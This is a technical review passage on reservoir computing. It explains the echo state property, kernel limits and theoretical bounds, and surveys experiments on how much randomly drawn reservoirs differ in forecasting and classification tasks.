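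Each random draw therefore has exactly one best readout. Training the readout involves no shuffling, learning rate or starting value, so for given data and settings, all the variation between runs comes from the draw of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W$. One still has to run the reservoir to find out what a draw will do, but training the readout is then a single calculation. For Martinuzzi's networks, this calculation requires inverting a 300 × 300 matrix to get 900 readout weights, and he ran all his experiments on a laptop.

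### The starting state and the random weights

In reservoir computing, "initialisation" can refer to the starting state $x(0)$ or to the random weights. Tan and colleagues mean the starting state when they write, correctly, that the initialisation of a network with echo states does not matter. Martinuzzi is also right that initialisation is critical to performance, but is referring to the random weights.

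A reservoir with a single linear neuron shows the difference:

$$x(t) = 0.5\,x(t-1) + u(t).$$

We can run it twice on the same inputs, starting once from 0 and once from 1. The inputs cancel when we subtract one run from the other, so the difference halves at every step. After ten steps the difference is $0.5^{10} = 1/1024$.

Now change the weight from 0.5 to 0.8. Long after the start, the two reservoirs have the states

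$$\sum_{k\ge 0} 0.5^k\,u(t-k) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k\ge 0} 0.8^k\,u(t-k).$$

After a single input of 1, the state of the first reservoir is 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the state of the second is 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. An input from five steps ago therefore counts for 3% of its original size in the first and 33% in the second. This difference never fades, however long both reservoirs run. The readout can't remove it either, because it can only multiply the state by a constant, and no constant turns one sequence into the other.

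Running the reservoir for a while before using its states therefore removes the effect of the starting state, but the effect of the random weights is permanent.

### The echo state property

The echo state property generalises this loss of the starting state. Grigoryeva and Ortega (2018), in *Echo state networks are universal*, define it for inputs that reach back infinitely far. A network has the property if, for every such input sequence, exactly one sequence of states satisfies the update equation. The current state then depends only on the input history and the fixed weights.

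One way to guarantee the property is to make every update a contraction, which brings any two states closer together. The slope of tanh is never above one, so for two states $x$ and $x'$ that receive the same input,

$$\lVert x(t) - x'(t)\rVert \le \lVert W\big(x(t-1) - x'(t-1)\big)\rVert \le s\,\lVert x(t-1) - x'(t-1)\rVert$$

where $s$ is the largest singular value of $W$, the most that $W$ can stretch any vector in one step. If $s$ is below one, differences between states shrink at least as fast as $s^t$.

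Practitioners usually control a different number, the spectral radius, which is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $W$. It describes how fast vectors grow or shrink in the long run when one multiplies them by $W$ again and again. A common shortcut is that a spectral radius below one guarantees the echo state property. This is true of linear reservoirs but not of reservoirs with tanh. Take two neurons with no input, no offset and the weights

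$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 8 & -4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are zero, so the spectral radius is zero, the lowest possible value. In a linear network, the state (1, 1) would become (2, 4) after one step and (0, 0) after two, because the two neurons' contributions cancel exactly. With tanh, the first step gives (tanh 2, tanh 4), or about (0.964, 0.999). Tanh reduces the 4 much more than the 2, so the contributions no longer cancel. The network settles at about (0.945, 0.998) and stays there. If it starts at (0, 0), it stays there, and if it starts at (−1, −1), it settles at about (−0.945, −0.998). Its state therefore depends permanently on where it started, even though the input is the same. The largest singular value of this matrix is 10, so the contraction argument doesn't apply.

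The example shows only that the spectral radius can't guarantee the property. Its weights are carefully matched, so it doesn't show that random reservoirs often fail this way.

The condition on the singular value is safe but very strict. In a large matrix of independent random weights centred on zero, with few or no zeros, the largest singular value is about twice the spectral radius, so the condition requires a spectral radius below about 0.5. Grigoryeva and Ortega call the condition far from sharp and say others have improved on it considerably. In practice, people use much larger values. Tan and colleagues describe a spectral radius of 1 as a common choice, and Martinuzzi searched between 0.7 and 1.3.

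A value above one can work because strong inputs push the neurons into the flat parts of tanh, where differences between states shrink. For example, a single neuron with $x(t) = \tanh(1.2\,x(t-1) + u(t))$ and no input settles at either 0.66 or −0.66, depending on its starting state. With a constant input of 2, the slope of the update is never above 0.67, so the neuron settles at the same value from every starting state. The input, as well as the weights, can therefore determine whether the starting state matters.

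### Small errors stay small

Contraction also limits what happens if one gets the random weights slightly wrong. Suppose the updates of two reservoirs never differ by more than $\delta$ when both start from the same state and receive the same input, and one of them shrinks differences by a factor $r$ at every step. Each step then adds at most $\delta$ to the gap between their states, while the earlier gaps shrink. The total is at most

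$$\delta + r\delta + r^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-r}.$$

Grigoryeva and Ortega prove this for reservoirs in general. In the one-neuron example, changing the weight from 0.5 to 0.501 changes the state by at most about 0.004 if the inputs stay between −1 and 1.

Someone who knows a contracting reservoir's random weights to a few decimal places can calculate its states to about the same accuracy. By contrast, Summers and Dinneen found that when they trained a whole image network, changing one starting weight by one bit changed about a tenth of the answers. The readout of a reservoir is slightly less predictable than its states. It changes continuously with them, but a small change in the states can change it a lot if $\beta$ is tiny, and Martinuzzi's search included values as low as $10^{-10}$.

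The guarantee no longer holds in closed-loop operation, where the reservoir runs on its own predictions. To make a long forecast, one trains the readout to predict the next input and then feeds each prediction back in as if it were the real input. With $u(t) = W_{\text{out}}\,x(t-1)$, the update becomes

$$x(t) = \tanh\big((W + W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}})\,x(t-1) + b\big).$$

In closed loop, the trained readout is part of the recurrent network. If the one-neuron reservoir with weight 0.5 has a readout weight of 0.6, its effective weight becomes 1.1, and differences that used to halve at every step now grow by 10%. Chaotic systems amplify small differences, so a reservoir that imitates one well has to amplify them too.

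### How differences between draws average out

The individual neurons of two random reservoirs have nothing to do with each other, but the predictions may still be similar. One can rewrite the ridge solution so that the prediction for a state $x$ is

$$\hat y = Y\,\big(X^\top X + \beta I\big)^{-1} X^\top x.$$

The table $X^\top X$ has one entry for each pair of training steps. Each entry is the sum, over all neurons, of a neuron's activity at one step times its activity at the other. The vector $X^\top x$ contains sums of the same kind for the new state paired with each training step. The neurons affect the prediction only through these sums, so two reservoirs with the same sums make the same predictions.

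Dividing the sums by $N$ turns them into averages over neurons ($\beta$ must also be divided by $N$). If the neurons are drawn independently at random, each average approaches a fixed value as $N$ grows, by the law of large numbers. This limit, as a function of the two inputs, is a kernel, a measure of how similar the inputs are. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht analysed networks of this kind with one layer of random neurons, known as random features, and no recurrence.

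Cosine neurons make the calculation easy. Let each neuron compute $\sqrt2\cos(a\cdot u + c)$, where the weights $a$ come from a bell curve with variance 1 and $c$ is a random angle. The average product for two inputs $u$ and $u'$ then approaches

$$k(u,u') = e^{-\lVert u-u'\rVert^2/2}.$$

For inputs at a distance of 1, this is 0.607. The product for a single neuron varies a great deal from draw to draw, with a standard deviation of 0.84. The average over $N$ independent neurons has a standard deviation of $0.84/\sqrt N$:

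| Neurons | Limit | Standard deviation between draws |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.607 | 0.084 |
| 10,000 | 0.607 | 0.0084 |

With 100 neurons, one draw might give 0.52 and another 0.69. With 10,000 neurons, most draws give between 0.60 and 0.62. This is called self-averaging. The neurons are as random as before, but their randomness largely cancels in the average. Making the fluctuations ten times smaller takes 100 times as many neurons.

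*Reservoir Computing meets Recurrent Kernels and Structured Transforms* (2020) connects reservoirs with kernels in the same way, through both theory and simulations. The kernel now compares two input histories instead of two inputs. It is simplest in a linear reservoir without an offset. Let the internal weights have variance $\sigma^2/N$ and the input weights variance $\tau^2$, and let $k_t$ be the average product of the neurons' activities under the two histories $u$ and $u'$. When $N$ is large,

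$$k_t \approx \sigma^2 k_{t-1} + \tau^2\,u(t)\cdot u'(t).$$

Two histories count as similar if their inputs match, especially the recent ones. If $\sigma = 0.5$, the match between the inputs $j$ steps ago is weighted by $0.25^j$. With tanh, the formula is more complicated, but the principle is the same. *Comparison of Reservoir Computing topologies using the Recurrent Kernel approach* (2024) extends it to reservoirs that are sparse, deep (with several layers) or leaky (each neuron keeps part of its previous activity).

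The formula still depends on the initialisation scale, through $\sigma$ and $\tau$, but no longer on the random draw. In a large enough reservoir, a designer can therefore calculate the effect of the scale and ignore the draw. One can even leave out the neurons and do the regression with the kernel itself. According to the 2020 paper, efficient versions of this method can compete with ordinary reservoirs at predicting chaotic time series.

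The argument is less secure for reservoirs than for a single layer. A reservoir applies the same matrix $W$ at every step, so the states that $W$ acts on depend on $W$ itself, and the products are not independent. We would expect fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt N$ if this dependence is weak, but the law of large numbers alone doesn't prove it.

The amount of training data also matters. The fluctuation in each entry may be small, but $T$ training steps give a table with $T^2$ entries, and small errors in all of them can add up. Martinuzzi trains reservoirs with 300 neurons on 7,000 steps. At most 300 of the table's 7,000 rows can be linearly independent, so it can match the kernel's table closely only if that table is itself close to one with at most 300 linearly independent rows. He reports that reservoirs with identical settings can perform very differently, so the random draw of weights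 still matters at this size.

This fits D'Amour and colleagues' analysis of a fixed random layer, in which different draws have the same test error but compute different functions. The network and the dataset grow together in their model, so the network never becomes large compared with the data. Self-averaging of the score does not imply self-averaging of the individual answers, for which the network has to be large relative to the data. (A similar kernel describes fully trained networks in the lazy regime, in which the weights barely move.)

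### "Some reservoir works" and "a random one probably works"

Even if all large random reservoirs behave alike, they could all be bad at the task. Several theorems address what reservoirs can do, but they are easy to overinterpret.

Grigoryeva and Ortega's main theorem is an existence result about tasks that turn an input sequence into an output sequence. The inputs must be bounded, the outputs can't depend on future inputs, and the rule relating them can't change over time. The task must also have fading memory, meaning that inputs that were similar in the recent past lead to similar outputs, even if they were very different long ago. A moving average has fading memory, but an alarm that stays on forever once someone presses a button doesn't. For any task that meets these conditions and any error $\epsilon > 0$, there is an echo state network whose output is within $\epsilon$ of the correct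 one at all times.

The proof first approximates the task with a simpler kind of contracting system, then approximates that system's update with an ordinary neural network, and finally uses the $\delta/(1-r)$ bound to show that the small error in each update stays small over time. All the network's weights depend on the task, and none are random. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the network has the echo state property. Grigoryeva and Ortega say that the theorem does not fully explain why reservoirs with random weights work so well, and they leave that question open.

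Suppose a task requires one particular kind of neuron, and each random neuron has a 1% chance of being that kind. A network that solves the task exists, because one could build it with the right neuron. But a random network with 100 neurons has a $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, chance of lacking that neuron, and one with 1,000 neurons has a 0.004% chance. Knowing that such a network exists isn't enough to determine how many random neurons are needed, or whether the distribution of weights ever produces the right kind.

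Tan and colleagues cite a proof by Hart and colleagues that an echo state network will "with positive probability" form an embedding of the system that generates its input. An embedding means, roughly, that each state of the system corresponds to its own state of the reservoir. But a positive probability could be as low as one in a billion, so this result alone doesn't show that a typical draw of random weights produces an embedding.

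Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020) took up the open question in *Approximation Bounds for Random Neural Networks and Reservoir Systems*. They begin with a single layer of random neurons and contrast two earlier results. Barron showed that a network with $N$ neurons can approximate any function of a certain smoothness with an error of order $1/\sqrt N$. The hidden weights can be random, but their distribution depends on the function being approximated, so this is again an existence result. Rahimi and Recht obtained the same rate with a known distribution, but only for a class of functions that depends on the distribution, and it can be hard to tell whether a given function belongs to that class.

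The argument behind the second result explains why random neurons can be enough. One can write a suitable function as a weighted combination of all possible neurons,

$$f(u) = \int \pi(\omega)\,\phi_\omega(u)\,d\omega$$

where $\phi_\omega(u)$ is the activity of the neuron with weights $\omega$, and $\pi(\omega)$ is how much of that neuron the function needs. Now draw $N$ neurons from a distribution $p$ and give neuron $i$ the readout weight

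$$\frac{\pi(\omega_i)}{N\,p(\omega_i)}.$$

Neurons that the distribution produces too often get a small weight, and rare ones get a large weight. On average over draws, the output is exactly $f(u)$, and because it is a sum of $N$ independent terms, its error shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. The method fails if $p$ is zero, or far too small, where $\pi$ is large. In practice nobody calculates these weights, but their existence shows that the drawn neurons can be combined into a good readout, which the regression can look for.

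Gonon and colleagues prove that sufficiently smooth functions meet the requirement for many distributions, including the uniform one. However, the proof assumes a lot of smoothness. For neurons that output zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it, one sufficient condition is that a function of $q$ inputs has $q+3$ derivatives with finite total size. For a function of 100 inputs, this condition requires 103 derivatives.

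They then extend the result to echo state networks. Their procedure for drawing the weights has only three adjustable settings and doesn't depend on the task, and they give an explicit bound on the error for sufficiently regular tasks. This supports the stronger claim that a random reservoir probably works, but only for reservoirs drawn with their procedure. They also prove that the error is of order $1/\sqrt N$ for a variant in which the trained output weights feed back into the reservoir, but that variant needs a more complicated training method than a single regression.

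If two draws both come within some average error of the correct output, their outputs differ by at most twice that error on average. So where the theorem applies and the error is small, two random reservoirs with good readouts agree on typical inputs. Because the error is averaged over the inputs for which the bound is proved, the two reservoirs could still disagree on unusual inputs, as many of the fully trained networks did.

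### Will a good fit carry over to new data?

The approximation theorems show that a good readout exists, but regression has to estimate it from limited data. Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2019), in *Risk Bounds for Reservoir Computing*, point out that universality does not guarantee that a reservoir will do well on new data. They prove a bound on the gap between training error and expected error on new data from the same source.

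For random reservoirs, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, and its largest term after $n$ observations is proportional to

$$\frac{2}{\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}.$$

Going from 1,000 to 100,000 observations makes this term about eight times smaller. Making the reservoir larger doesn't shrink it. The bound also doesn't limit the training error, so a reservoir that is equally bad on training data and new data would satisfy it.

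The theorem assumes that the influence of the distant past on the data fades quickly. It also assumes that the random weights are independent of the data, although a researcher may tune their overall scales afterwards. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover the common practice of trying, say, 50 seeds and keeping the one that fits best, because the chosen weights then depend on the data.

The most restrictive assumption concerns the size of the internal weights. For a tanh reservoir, take the largest weight in each row of $W$, ignoring signs, and add these up over all $N$ rows. The sum must be below one. In a reservoir with 300 neurons, the largest weight in a row must therefore average less than 1/300. If all the weights come from a uniform distribution centred on zero, with none set to zero, this limits the spectral radius to about

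$$\frac{1}{300}\sqrt{\frac{300}{3}} \approx 0.03,$$

compared with the range from 0.7 to 1.3 that Martinuzzi searched. A reservoir with such small weights loses nearly all trace of an input after a step or two. Gonon and colleagues present the result as a theoretical justification for the success of random reservoirs, but it hardly covers the ones that people use. The evidence that those work on new data, and that one draw is as good as another, has to come from experiments.

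## How much do random reservoirs differ from one another?

Random reservoirs with the same settings perform almost equally well on some tasks and very differently on others. Their performance varies least when the score is an average over thousands of short forecasts, and far more when a task is all-or-nothing or the reservoir has to run on its own predictions for a long time.

### Short forecasts of many series

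In *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, Häußer (2026) tested echo state networks on 2,400 monthly and 1,200 quarterly series from the M4 Competition, a forecasting contest with data on industry, finance, population and other subjects. Each series had its own reservoir of at most 200 neurons, which forecast the next 18 months or eight quarters. Häußer ran the whole test with 30 seeds, changing only the random weights.

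The score is a forecast's average error divided by the average error, on past data, of a rule that repeats the value from a year earlier. Lower scores are better. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 30 seeds.

| Score | Monthly series | Quarterly series |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all series | 0.878 to 0.907 | 1.078 to 1.089 |
| Median over all series | 0.707 to 0.730 | 0.860 to 0.884 |
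| Worst single series | 7.1 to 60.4 | 7.2 to 7.3 |

The averages hardly depend on the seed. The worst monthly mean, 0.907, is high mostly because of one forecast that scored 60.4. The worst forecast from each of the other 29 seeds scored between 7.1 and 8.5. Replacing the 60.4 with an 8 would lower the mean by $52.4/2400 \approx 0.022$, to about 0.885, which is typical of the other seeds.

Forecasts for a single series can still differ visibly between seeds, as Häußer shows with two examples. The averages would hide even large differences. If the draw affected each series independently, the mean over 2400 series would have a standard deviation $\sqrt{2400} \approx 49$ times smaller than that of a single score. Without the seed that produced the disaster, the monthly mean has a standard deviation of about 0.004 between seeds, so single scores could have a standard deviation of about 0.2, nearly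 a quarter of the average score. The true figure would be lower if some seeds improve or worsen the scores of many series at once.

Small differences between seeds can also distort the choice of settings. Häußer compared 1,320 combinations of settings using only seed 42. The 30 best combinations for monthly data had mean scores between 0.878 and 0.890, a narrower range than the best combination alone produced across the 30 seeds. Much of the ranking among the top combinations may therefore be due to chance. Seed 42 also scored best of the 30 seeds on the monthly data, but Häußer warns against drawing conclusions from this, because the settings were chosen using that seed and the same data.

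### All-or-nothing tasks

*Optimal Connectivity of Random Boolean Networks for Reservoir Computing* (Vibe, Hubin and Nichele, 2026) studies reservoirs in which every neuron is either 0 or 1. At each step, a random table determines a neuron's next value from the values of the neurons connected to it. The reservoir receives a stream of random bits, and the readout is tested on three or five bits that arrived several steps earlier. In the majority task, it has to determine whether most of those bits were 1, and in the parity task, whether the number of 1s was odd.

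Vibe and colleagues compared 7,560 designs and built each one 20 times, with different random wiring and tables each time. Differences between reservoirs of the same design accounted for 17–45% of the variance in accuracy on majority tasks and 16–65% on parity tasks. In the best design for each task, the best of the 20 reservoirs beat the median one by 6 to 28 percentage points. Some reservoirs scored 100% on parity even though the median reservoir of the same design scored about 51%, hardly better than guessing.

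The reservoirs with perfect scores also got at least 99.86% on a separate test set, whereas the best seeds in Jordan's image networks lost their advantage on new images. It therefore makes sense to draw many reservoirs and keep the best. But the variation between draws also makes it hard to compare designs. In designs where few neurons received the input, those that scored best in one set of reservoirs lost 3.4 to 10.5 points on average when Vibe and colleagues rebuilt them with new draws.

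Parity may be so sensitive to the draw because a linear readout cannot compute it from separate bits. For two bits $a$ and $b$, the parity is

$$a + b - 2ab.$$

The readout can add $a$ and $b$ but cannot multiply them, so some neuron's signal has to depend on both together. For five bits, the formula includes the product of all five, and the reservoir has to form it before losing any of them. Majority is easier because one can often guess it from the bits that remain. Vibe and colleagues do not explain what distinguishes the perfect reservoirs from the others.

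### Long forecasts of chaotic systems

Researchers often test reservoirs on the Lorenz system, three equations from a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere. Its state never repeats exactly, but it settles onto an attractor, a set of states that nearby paths approach and then never leave. Because the system is chaotic, a small error grows roughly as $e^{0.91t}$. An error of 0.001 reaches 1 after about 7.6 units of time, so no forecast can follow the exact path for long. A good reservoir still stays on the right attractor and reproduces the system's long-run statistics, known as its climate.

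In *Good and bad predictions*, Haluszczynski and Räth (2019) tested how often this works. For each spectral radius in a range, they drew 1,000 random reservoirs of 300 neurons, trained them on the same path, and let each one run on its own predictions for 10,000 steps. Reservoirs with the same spectral radius differed only in the random draw, yet their short-term forecasts and climate both varied strongly.

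One measure of climate is the correlation dimension, which describes how a path fills the space around it. It is 0 for a single point, 1 for a simple curve and about 2 for the Lorenz attractor. With a spectral radius of 0.3, one reservoir's forecast had a dimension of 1.992, while another's had practically collapsed to a point, with a dimension of 0.007.

Haluszczynski and Räth point out that earlier studies had used only one or a few random reservoirs. For example, Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2017) reported in *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents* that a reservoir with a spectral radius of 1.2 reproduced the Lorenz climate and one with a radius of 1.45 did not. With so few reservoirs, the difference could be due to the radius or to chance.

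### How the loop magnifies small differences

In closed-loop operation, every prediction error goes back into the reservoir as input. Errors along the attractor only move the forecast to another point on it, so the climate stays right. Errors that lead away from the attractor are the dangerous ones. A simple model of their size $d$ is

$$d(t+1) = \mu\,d(t) + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the new error that the readout makes at each step, and $\mu$ is the factor by which the loop multiplies the existing deviation. If $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\mu = 0.9$, the deviation levels off at $0.001/(1-0.9) = 0.01$. If $\mu = 1.1$, it exceeds 1 after 50 steps. These two reservoirs predict one step ahead equally well, but only the one with $\mu = 0.9$ stays near the attractor.

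Lu, Hunt and Ott (2018), in *Attractor Reconstruction by Machine Learning*, argue that a reservoir is likely to reproduce the climate if the states it passed through during training are attracting when it runs alone, so that it returns to them after a small deviation. The regression does not ensure this, because all the training data come from the attractor. This resembles underspecification, since a reservoir with a small one-step error may or may not be stable when it runs alone, depending on the random draw.

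*Chaotic attractor reconstruction using small reservoirs* (Jaurigue, 2024) reports the same pattern in reservoirs of only 20 neurons, which were connected randomly, in a ring, or only from each neuron to itself. The three kinds had very similar one-step errors on the Lorenz system, though random wiring did slightly better. But when the reservoirs ran on their own predictions, nearly 90% of those without connections between neurons stayed within reasonable bounds over a wide range of spectral radii, while most of the randomly connected reservoirs and rings quickly diverged.

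Some of Jaurigue's reservoirs produced a convincing Lorenz attractor for hundreds of Lyapunov times and then suddenly settled at a fixed point, so a reservoir can pass a long test and still fail later. A Lyapunov time is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of $e$, here about 1.1 time units. The 100 runs at each setting differed in both their random weights and the starting point of the Lorenz path, so the differences in their results do not come from the weights alone.

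### Calculating when the loop is stable

For a simpler target, Qian and Fiete (2024), in *Fundamental performance bounds on time-series generation using reservoir computing*, derived a formula for the point at which closed-loop operation becomes unstable. They train a reservoir to produce a sine wave with amplitude $A$ and angular frequency $\omega$. Its neurons change continuously in time:

$$\frac{dh_i}{dt} = -\frac{h_i}{\tau} + g\sum_j J_{ij}\tanh(h_j) + K_i z$$

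where $h_i$ is the internal state of neuron $i$, $\tau$ is the time it takes to decay, $J_{ij}$ are the random connections, $g$ sets their overall strength, and $K_i z$ is the output $z$ fed back to the neuron.

Suppose the reservoir is producing the right wave and something disturbs it slightly. The decay term shrinks the disturbance, while the connections can amplify it. The amplification is strongest when the neurons are near zero, where tanh is steep, and weakest when they are near its flat ends. Qian and Fiete then make a mean-field approximation, which replaces the state of each neuron with the average state $\bar h(t)$. If every $K_i$ is 1, this average is a sine wave with amplitude

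$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{1/\tau^2+\omega^2}},$$

and a disturbance of size $\delta$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\ln\delta}{dt} = -\frac{1}{\tau} + g\big(1-\tanh^2\bar h(t)\big).$$

The wave is stable if the right-hand side is negative on average over one cycle. For $\tau = 1$ and $g = 1.5$, the average of $\tanh^2\bar h$ has to exceed one third, which happens when $\bar h$ has an amplitude of about 1. The output must therefore satisfy roughly

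$$A > \sqrt{1+\omega^2}.$$

A slow wave with a period of 30 needs an amplitude just above 1, while a fast one with a period of 1 needs an amplitude of more than 6. Strong feedback stabilises the reservoir for the same reason that strong input can.

Qian and Fiete checked this with 1,000 neurons and 20 random networks for each combination of amplitude and period. Below the predicted boundary, none of the three training methods they tried worked. The output followed the target while training kept correcting the weights, but drifted away once the corrections stopped. Above the boundary, training could still fail because the method did not find the right weights. When they varied the connection strength instead, the formula was less accurate for large $g$.

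The formula depends only on the overall strength $g$ of the connections, not on the individual connections $J_{ij}$. It can therefore predict which designs will fail in closed-loop operation, but not which of two random draws near the boundary will fail. Qian and Fiete also tested it on sine waves, which are much simpler than chaotic paths.

### Reservoirs without a random draw

One way to avoid bad random draws is to build the reservoir by fixed rules. Martinuzzi compared ten such designs with random reservoirs on 91 chaotic systems with three variables each. In the fixed designs, all connections between neurons have a weight of 0.1 and follow a simple pattern, such as a delay line, in which each neuron passes its activity to the next, or a cycle with jumps, which is a ring with regular shortcuts. The input weights all have the same size, and the digits of $\pi$ determine their signs.

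The error is the difference between the correlation dimension of the true attractor and that of the forecast, and values above about 1.6 mean complete failure. Martinuzzi ran each design 20 times on every system and recorded the mean and standard deviation of the error. The median results over the 91 systems were:

| Design | Median error | Median standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 | 0.43 |
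| Cycle with jumps | 0.34 | 0.12 to 0.27 (range over all ten fixed designs) |

The cycle with jumps had the lowest error, followed by the delay line with 0.41. Nine of the ten fixed designs beat the random reservoirs. The advantage looks smaller by number of successes, since the cycle with jumps kept its error below 0.5 on 57% of the systems and the random reservoirs on 48%. The fixed designs also had more extreme failures. A fixed reservoir removes the variation between draws, but it can still be a bad match for a particular system.

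The standard deviation of 0.43 is not a pure effect of the draw, because the 20 runs also start the chaotic system from different points. The fixed designs have no draw, so their whole spread of 0.12 to 0.27 must come from the starting points. If these contributed just as much to the spread of the random reservoirs, independently of the draw, the draw would account for between

$$\sqrt{0.43^2-0.27^2}\approx 0.33 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{0.43^2-0.12^2}\approx 0.41.$$

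This estimate is rough, because random reservoirs may be more sensitive to the starting point and medians over systems don't combine exactly this way.

The comparison of errors has a weakness too, because the random and fixed reservoirs were set up differently. Martinuzzi tuned the spectral radius, the number of connections and the regression penalty $\beta$ for the random reservoirs, but only $\beta$ for the fixed ones. However, the fixed designs could use smaller nonzero penalties, down to $10^{-17}$, compared with $10^{-10}$ for the random reservoirs. In one example with a delay line, the best value was $10^{-12}$, and a penalty 100 times larger made a fixed design fail completely on the same kind of test. The input weights and offsets also differed. Some of the fixed designs' advantage may therefore come from these choices and not from the absence of randomness.

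Martinuzzi also shows that a cycle with jumps can model five different systems using the same settings, with errors between 0.06 and 0.30. Random reservoirs with settings tuned for one of these systems had errors of 0.48, 1.72, 1.70 and 1.60 on the other four. Each result comes from a single run, so it's unclear how much of the random reservoirs' error is due to the settings and how much to an unlucky draw.

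Some forecasting problems remain even without the random draw. One is predicting which of a system's several attractors it will reach from a given starting state. A pendulum swinging above three magnets, for example, eventually comes to rest near one of them. Zhang and Cornelius (2023), in *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, found that an echo state network could identify the right attractor only after receiving real data for almost the entire trajectory. A reservoir needs such a warm-up to lose the effect of its own starting state, but a warm-up this long leaves little to predict.

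They then tried next-generation reservoir computing, which replaces the random neurons with a fixed list of functions of recent inputs. This removes the dependence on a random draw, and the method needs hardly any warm-up. It predicted the final attractor accurately if the list included the exact nonlinear functions in the system's equations, but a tiny error in these functions could make its predictions no better than chance. Accurate prediction therefore required knowing these functions in advance.

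### Can one recognise a good draw?

The spectral radius is the best-known property of a reservoir, but it does not distinguish draws of the same design, because researchers usually rescale the weights of every draw to the same radius. Haluszczynski and Räth drew 1,000 reservoirs with the same spectral radius for each setting, and the forecasts still differed greatly.

The number of symmetries in the network is a more direct measure of how useful its neurons are. A symmetry is a way of swapping neurons that leaves the network unchanged. Interchangeable neurons may end up with the same activity, so that the readout gains nothing from having both. Carroll and Pecora (2019), in *Network Structure Effects in Reservoir Computers*, began with a network of 100 neurons and 9,800 connections, all with a weight of +1, which had about $9\times10^{51}$ symmetries. They changed randomly chosen connections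 to −1 and tested 20 networks for each number of changes. Networks with more symmetries made larger errors when estimating one Lorenz variable from another.

But after about 100 changes, the only remaining symmetry was the one that leaves every neuron in place. In an ordinary reservoir, whose weights are random decimal numbers, two neurons almost never have exactly matching connections. Symmetry therefore explains why some regular networks do badly, but it can't be used to rank typical random reservoirs.

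Carroll and Pecora also measured how many independent signals the neurons produce (the covariance rank) and how well a readout can reproduce past inputs (the memory capacity). As they changed more connections, both measures increased and the error generally fell. But reservoirs with tanh neurons made larger errors than reservoirs with another type of neuron, despite having a higher rank and more memory. These measures can therefore help only when comparing reservoirs with the same type of neuron. The experiment also mostly shows trends between groups of networks, rather than which of 20 similar networks will be best.

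Vibe and colleagues looked for a measure that would predict the accuracy of individual Boolean reservoirs. A good reservoir should keep different inputs apart without reacting to irrelevant differences, so they counted how many independent states the reservoir reaches from different input streams and subtracted the count for streams that share some of their bits. They tried 12 versions of this measure on parity tasks in which the readout used the sum of the states over time. Two versions had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.39 with accuracy, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The other ten had a correlation of at most 0.11.

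Conditional Lyapunov exponents measure how quickly two copies of a reservoir with different starting states converge while they receive the same input. J. D. Hart studied their effect on attractor reconstruction in 2024. Unlike the spectral radius, these exponents depend on the input and can differ between draws with the same radius. They describe the reservoir before its predictions are fed back as input. In the one-neuron reservoir whose weight rises from 0.5 to 1.1 in closed loop, the exponent rises from $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$ to $\ln 1.1 \approx +0.10$, so copies of the driven reservoir converge quickly but the closed loop is unstable.

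The spectral radius of $W + W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$, the matrix of the closed loop, takes the feedback into account. Calculating it requires training the readout first, which takes only one regression. Jaurigue found that smaller values went with more stable attractors. But the evidence comes from comparing kinds of wiring and overall settings, so it's uncertain how well the measure would work for picking the best of many random reservoirs drawn from one design.

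For now, the more dependable approach is to train several reservoirs and test each one in closed-loop operation. If only 20% of draws work, 14 attempts give a 96% chance of finding at least one that does. This takes little compute for reservoirs, but each run of a fully trained network takes so much that an early forecast would be valuable. Haluszczynski and Räth found that reservoirs with better short-term forecasts also tended to reproduce the climate better, so even a short test helps, though it doesn't guarantee that a longer forecast will stay accurate. One of Martinuzzi's random reservoirs had an error of only 0.08 over 900 steps, but 1.4 when the forecast continued to 2,500.

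## What happens when parts of a larger network stay random?

In a reservoir, everything except the readout stays random. Researchers have also built networks in which they froze only some parts at their random values, such as the memory, a few layers or the attention weights, and trained the rest. If such a network scores as well as a fully trained one, training those parts adds nothing to the score. Repeating the experiment with several random draws can then show whether the particular weights matter.

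### Random sentence encoders

A sentence encoder turns a sentence into a list of numbers, which a simple classifier can use to predict, for example, whether a film review is positive. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) tested three encoders with random, untrained weights. One multiplies the vector for each word by a random matrix and pools the results, ignoring word order. The other two, an echo state network and an LSTM, are recurrent. The LSTM also has gates that control what it stores and discards. For each task, they trained only a logistic regression on the encoder's output.

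They compared these random encoders with two trained ones: InferSent, which had learned from labelled pairs of sentences, and SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train. Averaged over ten tasks, InferSent scored only 1.7 points higher than the best random encoder, and SkipThought scored 0.4 points lower. The random draw of weights had a small effect, with standard deviations over five seeds of between 0.1 and 1.1 points.

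The random encoders, however, received word vectors that were already trained, so the random weights only had to combine them. Tests of word order show more clearly what training the encoder adds. In detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the encoder that ignores order got 49.8% right, no better than guessing, while the echo state network got 62.9%. Of the trained encoders, SkipThought got 69.4% and InferSent 57.3%. Random recurrence evidently preserves some information about word order, and training can preserve more, but doesn't always.

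### An untrained memory

Training a recurrent network is hard because its weights affect the state at every step. A mistake at step $T$ may come from something the network failed to store at a much earlier step $k$. To correct it, training has to work out how the state $h_k$ affected the state $h_T$, which takes one factor for every step in between:

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_k} = \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\,\frac{\partial h_{T-1}}{\partial h_{T-2}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{k+1}}{\partial h_k}.$$

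Backpropagation through time multiplies together one factor for each time step. In a network with one neuron, these factors are ordinary numbers. If each is 0.9, their product over 100 steps is about 0.00003, so the early steps get almost no correction. If each is 1.1, the product is nearly 14,000 and the updates become unstable.

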